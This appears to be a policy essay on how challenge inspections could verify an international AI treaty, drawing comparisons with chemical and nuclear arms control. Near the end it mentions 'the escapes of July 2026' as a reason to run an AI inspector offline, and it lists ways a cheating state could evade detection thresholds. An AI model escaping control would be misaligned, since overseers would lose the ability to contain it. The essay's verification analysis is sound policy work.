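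How much time inspectors have depends on the treaty's limit on training compute and the size of the data center. Under the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a data center with 10,000 H100s could complete four forbidden training runs in the five days between notice and entry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A cluster of 100 chips would need months for one run, but satellites would probably miss it. So the sites that are easiest to see can also finish first. If the limit were 100 times higher, the large data center would need about four months for a run, so inspectors could arrive before it finished.

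Late exposure still has some value because the other country can respond. If it is worth 30 instead of 100, the expected benefit of inspecting the undeclared data center in the table would fall from 54 to 16.2, slightly less than the expected cost of 16.9. The government would then not request an inspection even in its strongest case.

### How does AI compare with chemical and nuclear weapons?

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI data centers | AI labs |
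|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders find the site? | Often not, since a small laboratory may be enough | Reactors usually, enrichment plants less easily | Usually, if the site is large | Known companies yes, secret teams often not |
| Does permitted work use the same equipment? | Often | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| What evidence remains? | Munitions, traces and records | Particles that can last for years | Chips, logs and electricity records | Code, messages and what the staff remember |
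| What else could inspectors learn? | Industrial recipes | Locations and layouts useful for an attack | Computing capacity and security weaknesses | Research methods and unreleased models |
| Can a state undo the violation? | Yes, by destroying the weapons | Partly, by giving up material and equipment | Only if inspectors arrive before anyone copies the model | Hardly, because people remember what they learned |

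Large data centers are more like nuclear reactors than chemical laboratories, which makes states more likely to request inspections of them. AI labs are more like chemical laboratories, and inspectors could take away more valuable secrets from an AI lab.

The strongest reason to expect more requests is that exposing a violation may be worth more in AI. Sudan's chlorine did not threaten the United States, but a secret Chinese lead in AI might, and an American lead might threaten China. In the original example, the government would request an inspection if B, the value of exposure, rose from 100 to about 124. Two rivals might well value exposure at more than 124 if each believed the other could gain a lasting advantage.

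But a strong interest in the truth doesn't guarantee that a state will act. Dodge and Hochberg write that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War but lacked the political will to enforce it. Those governments had as much reason to worry about German rearmament as the United States would have to worry about a Chinese AI project. They already had the evidence, so an inspection would not have solved their problem.

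### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argued in August 2026 that the obstacles to inspecting AI make one another worse. His test case is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Both could continue to develop AI, but neither would be taken by surprise. He describes a loop:

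1. The inspected country fears espionage and limits what inspectors can see.
2. The inspectors see less, so they cannot rule out cheating.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

Better technology would not necessarily keep an AI inspection right from falling into disuse. AI tools could help a monitor detect a forbidden training run, but they could also help it extract secrets from reports that look harmless. For example, a series of compliance reports might reveal how often a lab runs experiments, and records of chip downtime might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems could learn from the data it hands over today. It might therefore share less data with a rival that has better tools.

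The third step is political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some doubt was unavoidable. Scientists could not settle how much doubt was acceptable, and Daley treats both numbers as political judgments. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

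Daley mainly asks whether governments could reach and keep an agreement, but the loop could also stop them from using an inspection right. Suppose American inspectors visit a Chinese data center, their hosts withhold the logs of military jobs, and the inspectors cannot account for 5 percent of the chip time. American critics of the agreement would say China was hiding something, while Chinese critics would say the Americans had come to spy and would want to show the next team less. Both F and C would rise after each such visit. Governments might use the right several times and then stop.

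The history of nuclear inspections gives some reason to doubt that an AI inspection right would fall into the same disuse. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before extending inspections to long-range missiles, which mattered more to them. Experience with inspections evidently did not make either country refuse further access. Baker concludes that if governments first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, the main foreseeable problems of verifying limits on AI training would be no worse than those they managed in nuclear arms control.

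Both arguments depend on that condition. An inspector who only counts chips would, like the missile inspectors, learn little beyond the count, so Daley's loop should be weak. It should be strongest in labs, where the evidence of a violation and the company's secrets are often in the same files.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) offers another reason for optimism. It argues that work on superintelligence would probably be distinguishable from most civilian AI, in which case inspectors could leave most commercial computing alone. This matters because Coe and Vaynman's theory holds that arms control fails when inspections reveal too much. The distinction may hold for hospitals and banks that use AI, but it is doubtful for the companies an inspector would most want to visit, because they sell their current models while they develop the next ones.

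### Two parties or many?

Alliances would matter least in an agreement between only the United States and China. If the treaty set up no council, the accuser would not risk losing a vote. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the suspected state. In this agreement, either suspect would itself be a great power and need no protector, but each country could respond to the other's violation without the UN.

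A small number of parties also helps because each government is less able to wait for another to take the risk of requesting an inspection. If the United States suspects China and does not request one, nobody else will.

Suppose that B is 150 in the decision rule. A single rival would then request an inspection, because the expected benefit of 27 exceeds the cost of 22.3. Now suppose that ten governments would each gain the same benefit from an inspection, but only those that request it bear the cost. Each would prefer that another make the request, a situation game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. If the ten cannot coordinate, each will hold back about 98 percent of the time in the standard solution, and the chance that nobody makes a request is about 81 percent. With F at 2 and C at 1, that chance falls to about 8 percent.

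Governments can act together, as 45 did when they questioned Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. A joint request would spread the consequences of making an accusation among them. But it would take time to organise, and each additional government that saw the evidence could leak it. Under a treaty about AI, the training run could end during a delay of several months.

More parties would also bring back the problem of votes. A council would probably have to handle requests and judge the findings, and many of its members would depend on American or Chinese chips, cloud services or trade, so they might prefer to abstain. However, Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral inspectorate are harder to dismiss as politically motivated than those of a rival's inspectors. This would make an inspection more useful to an accuser that needed to convince other governments.

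The parties would also have to agree on how they may use satellites and other intelligence tools. In the treaty data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, all ten promises not to interfere with such tools, and all seven bans on concealment from them, are in agreements between two parties. A treaty with many members might lack these provisions, and governments would then find it harder to identify the buildings they wanted to inspect.

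Even so, the United States and China might need other countries to join, because companies can rent chips abroad. Daley acknowledges that a working agreement would depend on the countries that host those chips. Inspecting a rented data center in a host country might be less confrontational than inspecting one in China or the United States. The host government may not know what its foreign tenants are computing, so another state could request an inspection without accusing it of anything.

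## Which designs would make an AI inspection right more likely to be used?

The drafters of an AI treaty could reduce the harm to a government from making an accusation or from an inspection that finds nothing, or they could take the decision to inspect away from governments.

### Quotas and random selection

An annual quota, like New START's 18 inspections a year, removes the accusation and makes a clean result unremarkable.

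The parties could also pick some sites at random. Suppose a country has declared 200 data centers and five of them break the rules. Twenty random inspections a year would have about a 41 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five in that year. A government with good intelligence could do better by choosing the sites itself, but choosing only suspicious ones would show the host which secrets had leaked. Mixing random choices with deliberate ones would hide this.

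At that rate, inspectors would visit each data center about once every ten years, so they would rarely arrive during a four-month training run. They would have to find the run afterwards in the logs, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that an operator might doctor those logs.

A quota for declared sites also doesn't cover undeclared ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows inspections of undeclared sites, but only if there is credible evidence and the Council approves unanimously. If the agreement dropped both conditions for three of the 20 challenge inspections a year, a party could send inspectors to any three buildings without giving a reason. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had a similar quota for undeclared areas. Governments would resist these inspections more than visits to declared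 sites, because a rival could choose a weapons laboratory. They might accept them if the inspectors could only check for AI chips and count them.

### Inspections that a secretariat starts

If a treaty's own staff can start an inspection, no government has to risk a counter-inspection or wait for another to go first.

An AI secretariat would need a low threshold for starting inspections as well as the power to start them. The IAEA has almost never used its power to start special inspections, but it often uses complementary access, which has a lower threshold.

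The inspecting body would also need protection from its members. The United States helped remove the OPCW's first Director-General in 2002, and unpaid US contributions left the organisation short of money in 2026. An official who sent inspectors to a secret American or Chinese data center could expect similar pressure. Funding paid in advance would help. So would a rule requiring the secretariat to inspect whenever certain conditions are met, because the official could then cite the rule as the reason for the inspection.

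### Uppsala's three layers

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University proposed an AI treaty organisation based on such a rule. It would have three layers:

1. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with measurements that operators volunteered.
2. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly, at a state's request, or on a routine schedule for the most important facilities.
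3. An automatic trigger would start a challenge inspection when the network measured an anomaly in computing, without any state having to make an accusation.

The proposed organisation would resemble the OPCW, particularly in how it involved industry, but its monitoring would draw on the nuclear test-ban treaty. The proposal is based partly on data from past treaties, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

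The trigger would get around states' reluctance to accuse a violator with a powerful protector. But the protector could still defend the violator's refusal or block a penalty afterward, as Russia did for Syria. The proposal leaves staffing, access rules and the calibration of the triggers to future work. Calibration will be the hardest of these to negotiate, because it determines whose buildings would set off a trigger.

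### The test-ban treaty has sensors but no trigger

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its sensors detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and very low-pitched sounds in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles. By February 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were certified and operating, according to the CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

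Under the treaty's text (CTBTO, 2023), only a party can request an inspection, even after the sensors detect a suspicious signal. The CTBTO shares its sensor data with every party, and a request must rest on that data, the party's own technical intelligence, or both. The suspected state then has 72 hours to explain itself, and the Executive Council must decide on the request within 96 hours of receiving it.

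Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve an inspection. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote, so if both sit on the Council, 20 abstentions among the other 49 members are enough to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where members vote to block an inspection rather than approve it, the same 20 abstentions would guarantee that it went ahead.

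The voting rule changes once the inspectors are at work. They must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and they may then continue unless a majority of all its members (26) votes to stop them. An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can add up to 70 more. The negotiators thus let an inspection continue by default but required a vote to start one.

An accuser also takes a larger formal risk under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which mentions only the cost of the inspection. If the Council finds that a state abused its right to request inspections, it can suspend that right and the state's right to serve on the Council, according to the CTBTO's copy of the test-ban treaty.

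Nobody has tested these rules in a real case, because the treaty has not entered into force. Forty-four named states must ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. In July 2026, Tonga, which is not one of the 44, became the 179th state to ratify, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026).

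A dispute over a suspected Chinese nuclear test shows that sensors can detect an event without identifying its cause. In early 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, on June 22, 2020. An American official put the magnitude at 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The treaty's sensors had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO could not determine their cause because they were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can reliably identify explosions. Connecticut Public (2026) reports that an outside seismologist also found no strong evidence either way, and that China called the charge groundless.

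The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that inspectors might have helped settle the matter if the treaty had been in force. But an automatic trigger set at 500 tonnes would not have led to an inspection. A trigger sensitive enough to detect events that small would also have responded to many earthquakes and mining blasts.

The treaty is therefore a precedent for the Uppsala scheme's sensors, but not for its trigger. Even the treaty's sensors have an advantage that an AI network would lack, because vibrations from an explosion cross borders and stations abroad can record them without the suspect's help. Satellites can photograph a data center, but electricity and cloud records come from the country where it is located, and a government hiding a data center could falsify them.

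Governments built most of the test-ban monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. They could likewise start monitoring large data centers while they negotiate inspection rights, but they would have to keep funding the monitoring. In August 2026, funding problems were threatening the test-ban network, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

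### From a power anomaly to the gate

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires owners to declare every large cluster of AI chips. In one member country, a building that its owner registered as a refrigerated warehouse and didn't declare as a cluster starts using an extra 12 megawatts day and night. That is enough to power about 12,000 H100 chips, which could complete a banned run in about 100 days. The monitoring network needs two weeks of readings to rule out a fault, so it reports the increase on day 14.

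Under an accusatory right, the report goes to every party, and one government asks the host for an explanation. The host takes the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, then replies that a tenant is mining cryptocurrency, which could be true. The government orders more satellite images, consults its allies and worries about a coming trade negotiation. Suppose it requests an inspection on day 75, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

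Under an automatic trigger, the secretariat must ask the host for an explanation, and the host has 72 hours to reply. If the secretariat cannot confirm the explanation from documents, it must send inspectors, again with 24 hours' notice.

| | Accusatory right | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Network reports the anomaly | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Host replies | Day 24 | Day 17 |
| Inspection request | Day 75, if a government makes one | Day 17, under the rule |
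| Inspectors reach the gate | Day 76 | Day 18 |
| Share of a forbidden run completed | 76% | 18% |
| If they find a cryptocurrency mine | The accuser has made a public mistake | The secretariat closes the case |
| If the host refuses entry | The accuser must organise a response | Any agreed penalties begin |

The trigger saves 58 days. Seven come from the shorter deadline for the host's reply, which could also be written into an accusatory right. The other 51 are the days the government spent deciding. That figure is invented but not excessive, since the United States held part of the Sudan dossier for about 20 months.

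### False alarms and thresholds

Ansari finds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often they would raise false alarms. Programs that use more detailed data from inside a computing cluster have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. However, nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work, and a monitoring network outside the cluster would have less data.

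Even 95 percent accuracy would produce mostly false alarms, because hidden data centers are rare. Suppose the network watches 2,000 large buildings, five of which hide AI chips, and correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It would flag about five hidden data centers and 100 ordinary buildings, so only one alarm in 22 would be real. If the treaty also required a second, independent sign with the same accuracy, such as a gap in chip sales records, the network would flag between four and five hidden data centers and five ordinary buildings, so nearly half the alarms would be real.

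A few false alarms might be useful, because if inspectors regularly visited buildings and found cryptocurrency mines, a visit would be little evidence of the host's guilt. But a hundred visits a year to ordinary warehouses would exhaust the inspectors and annoy their hosts, so documents should settle most cases without a visit. Baker and colleagues suggest that when findings are ambiguous, the inspecting side should ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious facility more closely, and only then ask for more intrusive access.

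Negotiators could also set the threshold too high for the trigger to be useful, since every government would want its secret military sites to stay below it. If the threshold were 50 megawatts instead of ten, a hidden site with almost 50,000 H100s could stay below it and complete the forbidden run in about 24 days. A cheater could also divide its chips among several small buildings, or hide the power use by putting the data center inside a power plant, as Wasil and colleagues note.

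A good threshold would soon become outdated. If researchers keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, after two years a site with little more than one megawatt could do what once required ten megawatts. Sensors may improve too. In September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). But better sensors do not help if the treaty requires the secretariat to ignore what they detect.

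The treaty would therefore need an easy way to change the threshold. The test-ban treaty lets its Council recommend technical changes, which take effect unless a party objects within 90 days. A single objection sends the change to a conference of all the parties, so one government can delay it. An AI treaty could instead lower the threshold by a fixed share each year unless a large majority voted against it. Governments that wanted a weaker threshold would then have to win that majority, and abstentions would count against them.

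### When the host refuses

No trigger can force a host to admit inspectors. In the scenario, the host could turn them away on day 18 as easily as on day 76. But a treaty can set consequences for refusal that take effect without a new decision from governments that would rather avoid making one.

The test-ban treaty has no automatic penalty. If a state fails to correct a problem, the parties may suspend its rights, recommend collective measures or inform the United Nations, but each step needs a further decision. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.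 Over a year later, inspectors still could not visit the bombed sites. An automatic penalty can get around a protector's veto, but the suspected state may accept the penalty rather than admit inspectors.

Under an AI treaty, refusing an inspection could itself count as a violation and stop the host's imports of advanced chips. The penalties should increase in steps, because governments are unlikely to carry out a severe threat over a small dispute. Wasil and colleagues similarly write that small-scale chip smuggling deserves a weaker response than a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues propose an emergency measure, under which the suspected state would switch off some or all of its declared clusters during an investigation. This would stop a violation at those clusters, but it would have a high economic cost and would not affect hidden clusters.

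Penalties of this kind would work best against countries that depend on others for chips. If the United States or China refused an inspection, the other would mainly respond by resuming its own AI development, which could end the agreement. A treaty could instead let the other side exceed its limits by a fixed amount until inspectors got in. The refusing country would lose some of what it gained from the treaty, and both would still have a reason to return to it.

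### Reports from insiders

Sensors will miss forbidden research that needs few chips, but an employee may know about it and report it. Normally, a government that receives such a report must still decide whether to accuse anyone. A treaty could instead make such reports grounds for entry, for example if two people who had not spoken to each other named the same building and the same kind of work. This would also ease the disclosure dilemma.

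The closest precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower programme, which since 2010 has protected people who report violations and paid them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million, or 20 percent. An AI secretariat could offer similar rewards, but unlike the SEC, it would often need to protect people from their own government.

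A government could prevent its engineers from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews with staff. An engineer who met an inspector would then attract no attention. Quota visits would also help protect sources, because inspectors can follow up a tip about a declared site during what looks like a routine visit. Inspecting an undeclared site where no anomaly had been measured would be riskier for the source, since the host could guess that somebody had talked. A rival could also plant false reports to get buildings of its choice inspected, so the secretariat would have to check each report before acting.

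### Answers that reveal little else

Governments will suspect inspectors of spying, and sometimes they will be right, as Iraq was in the 1990s. They would have less to fear if an inspection revealed only whether they were complying, as the neutron readings did for Soviet missiles.

At an undeclared data center, inspectors only need to know whether the building holds AI chips and how many, which they can find out without reading any code. At a declared one, they need to know what the chips have been computing. Baker and colleagues describe tests that would examine a company's models and data automatically and report only "yes" or "no". A one-word answer leaks almost nothing. Copying a large model could take terabytes, but a few kilobytes might be enough to give away a valuable algorithm.

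IFP describes an "AI inspector", an AI system that would read a company's secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The host country would need to know that the system could not leak anything, and the inspecting country would need to know that the host had not altered it to overlook violations. After the escapes of July 2026, both would probably also insist on running it on a computer with no outside connection.

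Short answers are also harder to trust, as the OPCW's blinding software shows. Inspectors could start with the short answer and, if the result is unclear, see more with the host's cooperation. Another solution is to make tampering visible. The IAEA puts numbered seals on nuclear material that a host can't break without leaving signs. Ansari argues that AI hardware should also reveal tampering, because no device is likely to withstand every attack by a determined government.

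Most of these methods are not ready, so for now checking the work at declared sites would expose more of the host's secrets.

### Inspectors and practice

By IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical methods for verifying how others use AI chips. Most people suited to be inspectors could also earn far more at companies than at the OPCW or the IAEA. Higher pay could solve part of this problem. An AI inspectorate with about 100 inspectors, as many as the OPCW has, could pay each of them $500,000 a year for $50 million in total, which is less than the OPCW's annual budget. Technicians can count chips and check seals, so not every inspector would have to be a leading researcher. Companies could lend specialists for the harder work, but those specialists might be inspecting a past or future employer.

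Regular practice inspections would train inspectors and teach hosts what to expect. According to the CTBTO (2025), the test-ban organisation, it held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and scheduled a third in Namibia for October 10 to November 20, 2026. It expected around 250 participants in Namibia and planned a scenario as close as possible to a real inspection. Such exercises address the worry that nobody would know how to carry out an inspection, but they do not make governments more willing to request one, as the OPCW's years of training show.

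Practice inspections would be more informative if the hosts tried to cheat. IFP proposes a contest in which teams from national AI institutes and companies would each run a small cluster, using less than one megawatt, under a series of mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken it. Unlike the British practice inspections, such a contest could show how often inspectors would catch a violator. If the cheating teams usually won, governments would know before signing a treaty that its inspections needed better methods.
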